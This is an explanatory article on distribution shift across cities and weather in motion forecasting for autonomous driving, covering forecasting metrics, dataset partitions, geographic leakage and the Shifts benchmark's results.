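# Distribution shift across cities and weather in motion forecasting for autonomous driving

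## What does a motion forecaster do, and what is distribution shift?

In automated driving, motion forecasting means predicting where other road users will be over the next 3 to 8 seconds from their recent movement and a map. It is also called motion prediction or trajectory prediction. Most current forecasting models, or forecasters, are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and the public recordings cover only a few cities, often in dry weather. Roads, driving habits and weather differ elsewhere, so the data a forecaster receives after training can differ from the data it was trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists unfamiliar road geometries, other traffic densities, other driving norms and new rules among the changes that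 a self-driving car can encounter.

### From tracks and a map to several possible paths

The unit of data is the scene, a recording several seconds long. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a proposal for standard robustness tests, describes a scene as the tracks of all observed road users, a map, and extra information such as which road users the model has to forecast. A track is a sequence of states, one per time step, each with a position and usually a speed and a heading. One moment in the scene divides every track into a history, which the model receives as input, and a future, which it has to predict.

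*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of driving data from six US cities. Each forecasting scene lasts 11 seconds and is sampled ten times a second. The model receives the first 5 seconds, or 50 positions, and has to predict the next 6 seconds, or 60 positions. The recording already contains what each road user did next, so nobody has to write down the right answer by hand. Each scene comes with an HD map, a detailed map of lanes, boundaries and crossings. Its core is a lane graph, in which the nodes are short lane segments and the links show which segment leads into which.

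In a country that drives on the right, a self-driving vehicle is heading north towards a crossroads, and its planned route goes straight on. An oncoming car is approaching the crossroads from the other side, heading south. The forecaster receives the lanes and the last few seconds of movement of the oncoming car and everyone else nearby. Many systems first shift and rotate the scene so that the car of interest sits at the origin. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a framework that converts several datasets to one format, does this. After that step, the compass direction of the street no longer matters, only the shape of the surroundings.

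The history and the map do not determine what the oncoming car will do, so the forecaster outputs several possible paths, each with a probability. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, give six as the typical number. This example uses three: the car goes straight on (probability 0.70), turns right (0.20) or turns left (0.10).

These paths go to the planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the vehicle's own path. Wilson and colleagues describe forecasts as the primary input to motion planning. If the oncoming car goes straight or turns right, the self-driving vehicle can cross the junction. If it turns left, it cuts across the vehicle's lane, and the vehicle has to brake. The forecasts therefore need to include the left-turn path and give it a high enough probability for the planner to act on.

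Benchmarks simplify this chain. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually supply clean tracks, whereas a vehicle on the road has to work from the error-prone output of its own perception system. They also point out that benchmarks score the forecast without measuring how a planner would have used it.

### Four metrics, worked through for one car

Suppose the forecast covers 3 seconds, with one position per second, and the oncoming car turns left. The table gives invented distances, in metres, between each forecast path and the car's actual path.

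| Forecast path | Probability | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.70 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Right turn | 0.20 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Left turn | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The minimum final displacement error, or minFDE, is the distance at the last time step between the true position and the closest forecast position. The left-turn path ends closest, 1.5 metres away, so minFDE is 1.5 metres.

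The minimum average displacement error, or minADE, is the distance averaged over all time steps, which here is (0.3 + 0.6 + 1.5) / 3 = 0.8 metres. Definitions differ slightly on which path to use. *LANet* (2025), which follows the official rules of Argoverse 2, uses the path with the best endpoint. *Motion Prediction*, the rules page for the robotaxi company Waymo's forecasting challenge, uses the path with the lowest average. Both rules give the same result for this car, but they would give different results if another path stayed close to the true path for most of the way and veered off at the end.

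The miss rate is the share of road users for whom every forecast path ends too far from the road user's true final position. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 metres. The closest path here ends 1.5 metres away, so this car does not count as a miss. Waymo uses separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and both vary with the forecast time and the car's initial speed. The limits apply in full above 11 metres per second, are halved below 1.4, and scale linearly in between, so a car that starts at 6.2 metres per second gets 75% of the full limits. Miss rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable. Under a fixed 2-metre limit, a city with slower traffic will also tend to have a lower miss rate even if the forecaster is no better there, because slow cars cover less ground.

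Brier-minFDE adds a penalty for low confidence in the closest path:

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to that path. For this car it is 1.5 + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.5 + 0.81 = 2.31.

This forecast scores well on the first three metrics, even though the forecaster put 70% of its probability on a path that ends 9 metres from the truth, and 90% on paths that would have let the self-driving vehicle drive on into the turning car. If the probabilities were swapped, so that the left turn got 0.70 and going straight got 0.10, the forecast would be far better for a planner. But minADE, minFDE and the miss result would stay the same, because none of them uses the probabilities. Only brier-minFDE would change, falling from 2.31 to 1.5 + 0.09 = 1.59.

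Even that correction is weak, because the penalty can never exceed 1, the equivalent of one metre, even when a forecaster gives no probability to what happens. A forecaster could keep the bad ranking and also score 1.59 if its left-turn path ended 0.78 metres from the truth.

The metrics also reward different predictions. Knoche and colleagues explain that minFDE improves when a model places several nearly identical paths on the most likely manoeuvre, because one of them will then end very close to the truth. The miss rate improves when the paths spread out over different manoeuvres. Many models train on a "winner-takes-all" rule, which corrects only the path closest to the truth and so favours minFDE over coverage. A recording also contains only one future, and no choice of formula removes that limit. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), a planning benchmark from the self-driving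 company Motional, gives the example of a merge that a driver could equally well make now or a little later. Distance-based metrics penalise whichever option the recorded driver did not take.

### When the situations change, and when the reactions change

Write X for everything the forecaster receives (histories and map) and Y for the path that the road user then takes. The traffic of a city has a distribution over pairs of the two, and that distribution splits into two factors:

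P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

When a forecaster is used in another city, how often each situation comes up can change, and so can what people do in it.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For a forecaster, the new city might have more roundabouts or slower traffic than the old one, while drivers in both cities behave the same way at a roundabout or at a given speed.

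In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so identical past tracks and maps can lead to different futures. For example, when two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, the driver on the left waits in one city, while the bolder driver goes first in another.

More data from the old city can help with a covariate shift. Suppose 1% of scenes in the old city contain a roundabout, compared with 20% in the new one. A training set of 10,000 scenes from the old city then has only 100 with roundabouts, so the forecaster probably handles them badly, though this barely affects its average score in that city. A million scenes from the old city would include 10,000 with roundabouts, all of them useful for learning to forecast in the new city because people drive roundabouts the same way in both. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025)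 treats covariate shift as a lack of data points, which more training data can fix "when possible".

Under concept shift, more recordings from the old city do not make the forecast more accurate in the new city. In the example of the oncoming car, suppose that 10% of drivers in exactly that position turn left in front of oncoming traffic in the old city, but 60% do in the new city because local custom allows it. A forecaster trained on a thousand recordings from the old city will estimate something near 10%, and training it on a million will make that estimate more precise. Only information from the new city, or from somewhere with the same custom, can correct the error.

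A forecaster's average error can be higher in a new city just because hard scenes are more common there, even if the forecaster learned nothing wrong. Suppose that its minFDE is 1 metre on ordinary roads and 3 metres at roundabouts in both cities, and that no model could do better. If roundabouts make up 1% of scenes in the old city and 20% in the new one, the average is 1.02 metres in the old city and 1.40 metres in the new one.

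If the old city has no roundabouts, more data from there won't include any. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls this support mismatch (the new place contains inputs that never occur in the old one) and shows that it leaves the usual measure of concept shift ill-defined. In this example, there is no old-city behaviour at roundabouts to compare with the new city's, so the change can't be neatly divided into covariate shift and concept shift.

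Whether a difference counts as a change in the inputs or in how people react to them also depends on what the input contains. The maps in Feng and colleagues' experiments include lane centres, road lines, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. They omit priority rules that are set by law but not signposted, so a difference in such a rule looks like people reacting differently to the same input. If the map recorded right of way, the same difference would be a change in the inputs, and a forecaster could learn it from any set of cities that included both rules. Weather works in much the same way. Unless the input records rain, a driver who brakes early on a wet road seems to be reacting differently to the same input.

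Some researchers classify shifts by their source instead. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) separates environmental shifts from shifts in motion behaviour. For environmental shifts, it uses the Shifts benchmark, which includes unseen cities, rain, sleet and snow. It creates shifts in motion behaviour by removing manoeuvres such as left turns from the training data. This division differs from the one between covariate and concept shift, since a new city can bring both of those at once.

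### What differs between two cities

In the table below, the examples from Las Vegas, Singapore, Pittsburgh and Boston come from Caesar and colleagues, the comparison of Miami with Detroit comes from Wilson and colleagues, and the map spacings come from Feng and colleagues. The speeds are invented for illustration.

| What differs | Example | Likely kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lane geometry | Up to 8 parallel lanes per direction at busy junctions in Las Vegas | Covariate |
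| Driving side | Left-hand traffic in Singapore | Covariate, with support mismatch if all the training data has right-hand traffic |
| Mix of road users | Motorcycles and mopeds 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit | Covariate |
| Customs | A local order of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh; double parking in Boston | Concept for precedence; double parking also changes the inputs |
| Speed | Similar streets with traffic at 30 km/h in one city and 50 km/h in another | Covariate |
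| Map conventions | Map detail of about 1 metre in the nuScenes dataset, about 0.5 metres in Waymo's | Covariate, though the road itself is the same |

The right-hand column is a judgement about the main effect, but a real change can have more than one. Having more mopeds in traffic changes the inputs, but car drivers used to mopeds may also have learned to leave them more room. Wilson and colleagues similarly note that pedestrian behaviour differs enough between cities that a model of it might not transfer.

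Map conventions differ from the other sources of shift because the dataset's makers choose them. Cities within one dataset normally share the same conventions, but separate datasets often do not. Datasets may also differ in the length of the motion history they provide, which is 5 seconds in Argoverse 2 and 1 second in Waymo's challenge. A researcher who trains on one dataset and tests on another therefore changes both the city and the format, and has to harmonise the formats before attributing a loss of accuracy to the city.

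A dataset also covers only part of each city. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan, reports that its Las Vegas recordings include drives between hotels and casinos on the Strip, which are typical routes for the company's robotaxis. A forecaster trained on them could encounter new lane geometry and a different mix of road users in a residential suburb a few miles away. A planner moved to another city has to handle the same differences and also change how it drives. In Singapore, for example, it has to account for other cars driving on the left and drive on the left itself.

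## How do driving datasets divide their data by place and weather?

A dataset usually comes with a partition, the rule that assigns each scene to training, development or evaluation. A forecaster learns from the training scenes, its designers compare versions of it on the development scenes (often called the validation set), and the published score comes from the evaluation scenes (the test set). If the rule ignores place, that score mostly measures how well the forecaster predicts motion on streets it was trained on. To test it in a new city or in rain, a researcher needs scenes labeled by city or weather and a rule that uses those labels.

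### Where the recordings come from

In the table below, the two Argoverse rows come from *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) and from Wilson and colleagues. The Waymo row comes from *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). Two newer collections span Germany and the United States: the L4 dataset from *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) and the drone recordings from *DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026). The nuPlan cities come from Caesar and colleagues. The figures for nuScenes, Lyft Level 5 and INTERACTION come from comparisons in other datasets' papers. The nuScenes labels and partition come from *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of models that draw maps from camera images. A dash marks an entry with no confirmed value.

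| Dataset | Recorded in | Size | City label | Weather label | How training and test data are separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | Pittsburgh, Miami | 324,557 scenes, 320 h | Yes | None described | Separate parts of each city |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | 250,000 scenes, 763 h | Yes | None described | At random, 80/10/10 |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | About 104,000 clips of 20 s, 574 h | None described | None described | 70/15/15, no geographic rule described |
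| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 h | Yes | Yes | By recording; streets overlap |
| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | – | Yes | – | – |
| Lyft Level 5 | One US city, 10 km of road | 170,000 scenes, 1,118 h | Only one city | – | – |
| INTERACTION | US, China, Germany, Bulgaria | 16.5 h | – | – | – |
| L4 | Stuttgart, Sunnyvale | 90,000 scenes, 274 h | Yes | None described | By recording file, 80/10/10, balanced by country |
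| DeepUrban | Munich, Sindelfingen, Stuttgart, San Francisco | 12 h | Yes | None described | 80/10/10 within each site |

Wilson and colleagues deliberately included scenes with rain and snow in Argoverse 2, but nothing in its forecasting scenes records whether the road was wet. Argoverse 2's separate set of camera and lidar recordings also lacks weather labels. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* could therefore check that its new partition of nuScenes spread weather and time of day evenly, but could not do the same for Argoverse 2.

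The datasets also offer a narrower choice of places than their number suggests. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, list 24 datasets with their countries and sensors. Only six combine recordings from a vehicle with an HD map, and five of those are wholly or partly from the United States. The sixth comes from Delft in the Netherlands and has about 10,000 samples, compared with 250,000 in Argoverse 2. Eight of the 24 contain German traffic, all of it filmed by drones. Training on a large American dataset and testing on a German one from this list therefore changes the sensor as well as the country. L4 and DeepUrban avoid that problem because each uses one recording method in both countries.

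### Four kinds of partition

The simplest split draws training and test scenes at random from the same streets, as Argoverse 2 does. This suits an operator who wants to know how well a forecaster will work in a service area its cars have already recorded. However, a forecaster that has learned only how people drive on those streets can score as well on this test as one that has learned how people drive in general.

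DeepUrban is an extreme case, since each of its drones records an area about 150 metres across. Because 80% of every site's scenes are in training, every test scene shows a place that also appears in training. Consecutive scenes can also share up to 5 seconds of footage, so if one is in training and the other is in test, the forecaster trains on some of the test footage. Demmler and colleagues prevent this in L4 by keeping each continuous recording file whole, though two files can still cover the same road.

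Argoverse 1 (Chang et al.) splits each city by district, with roughly an eighth of the city set aside for validation and a quarter for testing. The test streets are new, but the traffic laws, local customs and climate are the same as in the training data. A good score shows that the forecaster can handle unfamiliar junctions in a familiar city, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a city where people drive differently.

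*Localization Is All You Evaluate* criticises an earlier partition of nuScenes for dividing the data along large, uniform neighbourhoods, which left little variety within each set. Its own version uses smaller, hand-drawn regions so that residential, commercial and industrial areas appear in every set. However, smaller regions have more border, and a forecaster's input extends well past it. The map in an Argoverse 2 scene extends 100 metres from the path of the recording vehicle, so a training scene and a test scene on different streets can still contain some of the same lanes. Leaving an unused strip between districts would prevent this but would discard some data.

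Holding out a whole city directly tests zero-shot transfer, which means using a model in a new place without training it on any data from that place. CityTransfer does this for planners, and the Shifts benchmark combines unseen cities with unseen precipitation. Because road layout, customs, speeds and the mix of road users all change together, the test does not show which of them caused a loss of accuracy.

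One held-out city is also only one sample. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* tested a mapping model called MapTRv2 on Argoverse 2 three times, holding out different cities each time. It measured mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that is higher when the model draws map lines close to the true ones. The model scored 48.8 with Pittsburgh held out, 47.2 with Miami and 40.5 with the other four cities. The training data may explain part of that spread, since the model trained only on Pittsburgh and Miami in the last test. The paper recommends averaging over several such splits, which is sensible, but an average over three still gives a poor idea of how badly a model could do in the next city.

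The same paper offers two splits of nuScenes that it calls "city-wise", a name that can mislead. In both, the training set contains Boston and part of Singapore, and the evaluation set contains other parts of Singapore, which are separate districts, not separate cities, by the definitions used here.

A fourth option is to hold out scenes that share a measured property, such as sharp bends, dense traffic or rain, regardless of place. *Forecasting the Past* does this by removing left turns from the training data, and ControlledShifts is a set of tests of this kind. City, sensor and map format can stay the same, so a drop in performance is easier to trace to the held-out property.

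Feng and colleagues use a property that would suit such a partition. They run a Kalman filter, a simple method that extrapolates from past movement, and measure how far its forecast ends from the road user's true final position. This distance, the "Kalman difficulty", is near zero for a car that keeps going straight at a steady speed and high for one that brakes and turns. They use it to break down test results, but hard cases are present in training as well. A researcher could create a held-out group by training only on cases below, say, 10 metres and testing on those above.

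Measured properties are seldom independent, though. Dense traffic is usually slow, and some cyclists stay home when it rains, so holding out one property tends to hold out part of another. The cut-off is also artificial, because no real city consists only of cases above 10 metres. The property must also be measurable. Speed and curvature can be computed from the tracks and the map, but rain needs a label that most of these datasets lack.

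### Test scenes on streets seen in training

Geographic leakage occurs when test scenes lie on streets that also appear in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering the place. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this overlap in Argoverse 2. They write in its documentation that many forecasting scenes may take place at the same intersection, and that users can work out how scenes relate in space with the dataset's software.

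*Localization Is All You Evaluate* measured how much training and evaluation locations overlap in datasets used for online mapping, the task of drawing a local map from a vehicle's current camera or lidar data. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 45.0% and 41.9% in Argoverse 2. The researchers then re-split each dataset into sets from separate districts, keeping their sizes about the same, and retrained the models. MapTRv2's test score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 mAP on Argoverse 2.

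Two further observations make memory a convincing explanation. With the original partition, one model correctly drew road edges that were completely hidden in its camera images. And when the researchers took four times as many training samples from the same nuScenes drives, the validation score rose by up to 24.9 points under the original partition, but by no more than 0.7 with separate districts. The extra samples mostly helped the model to recognise places. Leakage inflated the scores but left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. It did change how useful some design choices appeared. Teaching a model to estimate depth clearly helped under the original nuScenes partition but hardly helped under the new one.

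The Argoverse 2 figures come from the 1,000 camera and lidar sequences. The forecasting set is a separate collection, and the locations of its training and test scenes probably overlap more, because it has 200,000 training scenes on 2,220 kilometres of road, or about 90 per kilometre on average. Coverage is surely uneven, but with a random partition few test scenes can be far from every training scene.

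This overlap may not help a forecaster the way it helps a mapping model. A mapping model has to produce the road layout, so on a street from its training data it can reproduce the layout it memorised. A forecaster with an HD map already receives the layout as input and gains nothing by memorising it. It could still benefit from memorising local behaviour, for example that most cars at one junction turn left, or that they slow down for a car park entrance missing from the map.

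Indirect evidence suggests that such knowledge would be useful. *Aware of the History* (2022) gave forecasters an extra input, the tracks that other road users had left at the same location, and their forecasts improved on both nuScenes and Argoverse. A location's past tracks therefore contain some information that its map and current traffic do not. The result does not show that an ordinary forecaster stores this information during training. To use it, the forecaster would also have to recognise the location, and after the usual shift and rotation it could do so only from the shape of the lanes. That may be enough, since Argoverse 2 records lane boundaries to the nearest centimetre and few junctions have exactly the same shape.

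So leakage probably inflates the scores of forecasters with an HD map too, but by much less than the 46 points lost in mapping. Measuring this directly would require training the same forecaster on a random partition and on a district partition of equal size. The mapping result applies more closely to systems that forecast from a map they build from camera images, because errors in that map affect the forecast.

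### Which scenes get recorded and kept

Even a carefully partitioned dataset is not a fair sample of traffic. Most recorded cars are parked or moving at a steady speed, so dataset makers often search for more interesting behaviour. Chang and colleagues found vehicles showing such behaviour in 320 of 1,006 hours of driving. Wilson and colleagues score each track for features such as sharp turns, hard braking, complex lanes and nearby crowds. Ettinger and colleagues search far more recordings for events such as merges and unprotected turns, and place the event near the middle of each 20-second clip.

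This selection makes the test harder and more useful, but the average error no longer describes ordinary driving. It can also hide differences between cities. Suppose that unprotected left turns make up 2% of recorded situations in one city and 8% in another, and that the search keeps 500 left turns and 500 merges from each. The two cities would then appear to have the same mix of situations, and a forecaster moved between them would face less covariate shift in the benchmark than on the road.

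Selection can also happen before recording. According to Ettinger and colleagues, INTERACTION's makers picked specific locations, such as roundabouts, and specific times, such as rush hour. Lyft's 1,118 hours all come from the same 10 kilometres of road, so they repeat a few situations many times.

Routes can also distort a comparison between countries. In L4, the Stuttgart recordings are fairly balanced between urban and rural driving, while the Sunnyvale recordings contain more highway. If a forecaster trained on one set does worse on the other, the cause may be the type of road rather than the country. L4 differs even more from Argoverse 2, which concentrates on city centres. Demmler and colleagues report top speeds of about 150 km/h in L4 and about 70 km/h in Argoverse 2.

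In *CAMNet*, Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025) point out that roundabouts are rarer in Argoverse 2's American cities than in Europe. They collected their own data in Modena, Italy, from position messages that vehicles broadcast to roadside receivers. Few vehicles are equipped to send these messages today, so the dataset leaves out most of the traffic, and about 98% of its 16,051 scenes contain a single vehicle.

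In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) independently checked Waymo's data against their own helicopter recordings of driverless taxis in and around Phoenix. They compared three situations: setting off at traffic lights, following another car and changing lanes. In all three, the Phoenix behaviour fell outside the range found in Waymo's data, which had too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking.

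Selection is only one possible reason for the difference. The Phoenix recordings date from 2023, whereas Waymo has added no new driving scenes since 2021, and the taxis' software changed in between. The cities also differ. Waymo also refines each track using sensor data from before and after each moment, which can smooth away a sudden stop. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot attribute the difference to a single cause. Whatever the mix of causes, hard braking will be rarer or gentler in a forecaster's training data than on the road.

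The Phoenix flights were also in clear, sunny weather, so the comparison doesn't cover rain. Recordings from cars have a similar limit if the operator keeps its vehicles off the road in storms. Such a dataset may contain a fair amount of drizzle but no heavy snow, so a test on its "bad weather" scenes would cover only weather in which the operator was willing to drive.

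## What did the Shifts benchmark find in unseen cities and precipitation?

The Shifts benchmark tests whether a forecaster trained on Moscow traffic without precipitation still works in other cities, where rain, sleet or snow may also be falling. Malinin, Gal and colleagues built it from recordings by the self-driving cars of the Russian technology company Yandex (*Shifts*, 2021). The average error of their simplest forecaster was 31% higher in the new cities than in Moscow. The change of city probably accounts for most of this increase, since at least 79% of the test scenes from the new cities have no precipitation.

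### The recordings and the partition

The dataset contains 600,000 scenes from Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States. Each scene has 5 seconds of history and 5 seconds of future, with five positions per second, so a forecast path has 25 positions. Labels give the location, season, time of day and precipitation (none, rain, sleet or snow).

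The HD maps include speed limits, lane priority and the state of traffic lights, so a forecasting model's input reflects some local differences in traffic rules. Malinin and colleagues use the weather labels only for analysis, not as model input, so any effect of rain on driving acts as a concept shift for their models.

The partition combines location and precipitation:

| Precipitation | Moscow | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv |
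|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training; in-distribution development and evaluation | Shifted development | Shifted evaluation |
| Rain | Unused | Shifted development | Shifted evaluation |
| Sleet | Unused | Unused | Shifted evaluation |
| Snow | Unused | Shifted development | Shifted evaluation |

The training set has 388,406 scenes. The development set has 27,036 in-distribution and 9,569 shifted scenes, and the evaluation set has 26,865 and 9,939.

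The task's web page, Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, differs from the paper by listing Tel Aviv under development and Innopolis under evaluation. The scene counts support the paper's version. Ann Arbor's 6,617 evaluation scenes and Tel Aviv's 3,322 add up to 9,939, the size of the shifted evaluation set, while Ann Arbor and Innopolis would total 11,633.

"No precipitation", shortened to "dry" below, means that nothing is falling, but the road may still be wet or covered in snow. Before partitioning, the training pool has 500,000 scenes, of which 287,457 are from winter. The partition removes the 111,594 scenes that are from other cities or have precipitation. Even if all of these were from winter, 175,863 winter scenes would remain, or 45% of the training set. The training set therefore probably includes many examples of driving on snowy streets.

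### How much accuracy the baselines lost

Malinin and colleagues trained two kinds of forecaster as baselines for other models to beat. The first is a behavioural-cloning model, a recurrent network that learns to imitate recorded paths one position at a time. The second is a deep imitative model, which builds a path by transforming random noise step by step. Both receive a bird's-eye image of an area 128 metres square around the vehicle, showing the map and the current state of other road users. Each forecast has up to five paths.

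They also tested ensembles of five models trained from different random starting points. Each model generates ten paths, all five models score all fifty, and the five paths with the best average scores become the forecast. The table gives minADE in metres.

| Model | Development, Moscow | Development, shifted | Increase | Evaluation, Moscow | Evaluation, shifted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
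| Behavioural cloning, one model | 0.818 | 0.960 | 17% | 0.829 | 1.084 | 31% |
| Behavioural cloning, five models | 0.765 | 0.887 | 16% | 0.777 | 1.014 | 31% |
| Deep imitative, one model | 0.750 | 0.818 | 9% | 0.759 | 0.942 | 24% |
| Deep imitative, five models | 0.719 | 0.786 | 9% | 0.728 | 0.918 | 26% |

The behavioural-cloning ensemble has a lower error than the single model everywhere, but its error still rises by about 31% on the shifted evaluation set. Malinin and colleagues expect ensembles to help because each model picks up different accidental patterns from the data, which partly cancel out. However, all five models learn from the same Moscow scenes, so none of them learns how people drive through a type of junction that is missing from those scenes.

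The results depend as much on which new cities are tested as on which model is used. The single behavioural-cloning model has nearly the same error on both sets of Moscow scenes, but its loss in the development cities is little more than half its loss in the evaluation cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. A team that measured the loss only during development would have greatly underestimated it in those two cities. One possible reason for the gap is that two of the three development locations are in Russia, and one of them, Skolkovo, is on the edge of Moscow.

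For the same model, the error at the end of the forecast (minFDE) also rises on the evaluation set, from 1.733 to 2.420 metres, an increase of 40%.

### What the average hides

The benchmark also gives a pooled score, the average over all evaluation cases. For the single behavioural-cloning model, the pooled minADE is 0.880 metres. If w is the weight of the shifted cases in that average, then

0.829 × (1 − w) + 1.084 × w = 0.880

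which gives w = 0.051 / 0.255 = 0.20. So Moscow makes up 80% of a score that is supposed to measure robustness to new conditions. Suppose a new model is 5% better in Moscow and 15% worse in the shifted cases. Its pooled score would be 0.879, slightly better than the old model's.

Shifted scenes make up 27% of the evaluation set but get 20% of the weight in the average. The average is over vehicles, so this implies that a shifted scene has about two thirds as many vehicles to forecast as a Moscow scene.

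That could affect the comparison between cities too, depending on which vehicles are missing. A parked car is easy to forecast, and the full pool of 50,000 evaluation scenes has more vehicles labelled as stationary (433,576) than as moving forward (413,920). Suppose a forecaster's minADE is 0.1 metres for stationary vehicles and 1.5 metres for moving ones in every city. If 48% of vehicles were stationary in Moscow and 30% in the new cities, the averages would be 0.83 and 1.08 metres. The difference is almost exactly the measured gap, even though the forecaster is equally accurate on each type of vehicle in every city.

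These shares and errors are invented, and the real shares may be much closer together. A researcher could check by using the dataset's labels for turning, braking, standing still and other manoeuvres, for example to compare left turns in Moscow with left turns in Tel Aviv. Malinin and colleagues do not report errors by manoeuvre.

### Place and precipitation change together

Every shifted scene comes from a new city and some also have precipitation, so the benchmark's scores do not show how much each affects performance. But the scene counts limit how much precipitation could matter. Of the 50,000 scenes in the evaluation pool, 5,726 have precipitation. Moscow has 30,534 of the pool's scenes, and the benchmark uses the 26,865 dry ones, so the other 3,669 must have precipitation. That leaves 2,057 scenes with precipitation across the other five cities. Even if all of them came from Ann Arbor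 and Tel Aviv, they would make up only 21% of the shifted evaluation set.

The new cities probably explain most of the gap, though part of their effect could come from a different mix of parked and moving cars. If the change of city did no harm, the single behavioural-cloning model's minADE in the 2,057 scenes with precipitation would have to be about 2.06 metres to bring the shifted average up to 1.084, assuming that scenes with and without precipitation have equally many vehicles. That is two and a half times its error in dry Moscow, which seems too much for precipitation alone.

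The unused Moscow scenes could be used to test the effect of precipitation directly, by running a forecaster trained on dry Moscow scenes on the 3,669 evaluation scenes with precipitation and comparing its error with that on the dry ones. The scenes with precipitation would give about 53,000 forecasts at the training set's average of 14.5 vehicles per scene, enough to detect even a small difference. The comparison should match scenes by season and time of day, because snow falls in winter, when more of the driving is in the dark. Testing the same forecaster on dry scenes from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv would isolate the effect of changing city.

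Malinin and colleagues provide software for making such partitions, but their own forecasting results treat the shifted set as a whole. Two later studies of the same partition also treat it as a whole: *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) and *Forecasting the Past*.

Malinin and colleagues did try to separate two shifts in another of the benchmark's tasks, predicting air temperature. Their original training data lacked both the climates and the months of the shifted test data. An ensemble trained on these data had a root-mean-square error of 2.37 °C on the shifted data. The error fell to 2.26 °C when they added other climates to the training data, 2.16 °C when they added other months, and 2.04 °C when they added both. The missing months therefore seem to have mattered more than the missing climates,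 although the additions also made the training set larger. The same design would work for motion forecasting, by adding Moscow scenes in rain and snow, dry scenes from other cities, or both.

### Which scenes Yandex kept

The 600,000 scenes were selected from a much larger set that Yandex's fleet recorded over eight months. The selection favoured scenes in which the fleet's own forecaster made mistakes and places where the fleet drove less often. Forecasting errors on the benchmark are therefore probably higher than in ordinary traffic.

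The way scenes were selected could make the gap between cities look too small or too large. If Yandex picked only the hardest scenes from its many Moscow recordings but kept most of what it had from Ann Arbor, the Moscow test would be unusually hard and the gap would look too small. But if the fleet's forecaster made mistakes in new cities that it did not make in Moscow, the selection would favour those cases and make the gap look too large.

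Yandex also removed scenes with any onboard system failure or physically impossible tracks, such as those showing unrealistic acceleration. Heavy rain or snow could well make such faults more common, in which case the dataset would contain too little of the worst weather. The scores also exclude vehicles that the sensors lost during the 5-second forecast, and precipitation may make such losses more likely.

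### Two metrics that use the probabilities

Because minADE ignores the probabilities of the paths, Malinin and colleagues also report weightedADE, which averages the errors of all paths, weighted by probability:

weightedADE = p₁ × ADE₁ + p₂ × ADE₂ + …

where ADE is a path's average distance from the truth. For the earlier example of the oncoming car that turns left, with the paths in the order straight on, right turn and left turn, weightedADE is 0.70 × 4.2 + 0.20 × 7.4 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 4.50 metres. With the probabilities of the straight path and the left turn swapped, it falls to 2.46 metres.

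The weightedADE metric penalises a forecaster for covering several possible manoeuvres. Malinin and colleagues illustrate this with a road user who is equally likely to end up near +10 or near −10 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1 around each point. One forecaster correctly predicts both points with a probability of 0.5 each. Another predicts 0 both times, where the road user almost never goes. They give an expected weightedADE of 201.5 for the first and 101.5 for the second, so the worse forecast gets about half the error.

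Those values are averages of squared distances, but weightedADE uses plain distances. With plain distances, the correct forecast scores about 10.4 and the useless one 10.0. The useless forecast still has the lower error, but only by 4%.

Plain distances also change which forecast is best when one outcome is more likely than the other. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for +10 and 40% for −10. Predicting both points with those probabilities scores 10.0, as does predicting 0, but putting all the probability on +10 scores a better 8.5. A forecaster trained to minimise weightedADE would therefore often drop the less likely manoeuvre rather than predict a path down the middle. That is a serious fault in forecasts used by a planner, as the left-turning car example showed.

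To avoid this, the benchmark uses a metric called corrected negative log-likelihood, or cNLL. It surrounds each forecast position with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1 metre, and measures how likely the true path was under the whole forecast. Without the constant terms, the formula is

cNLL = −ln Σₖ pₖ exp(−½ Σₜ dₖₜ²)

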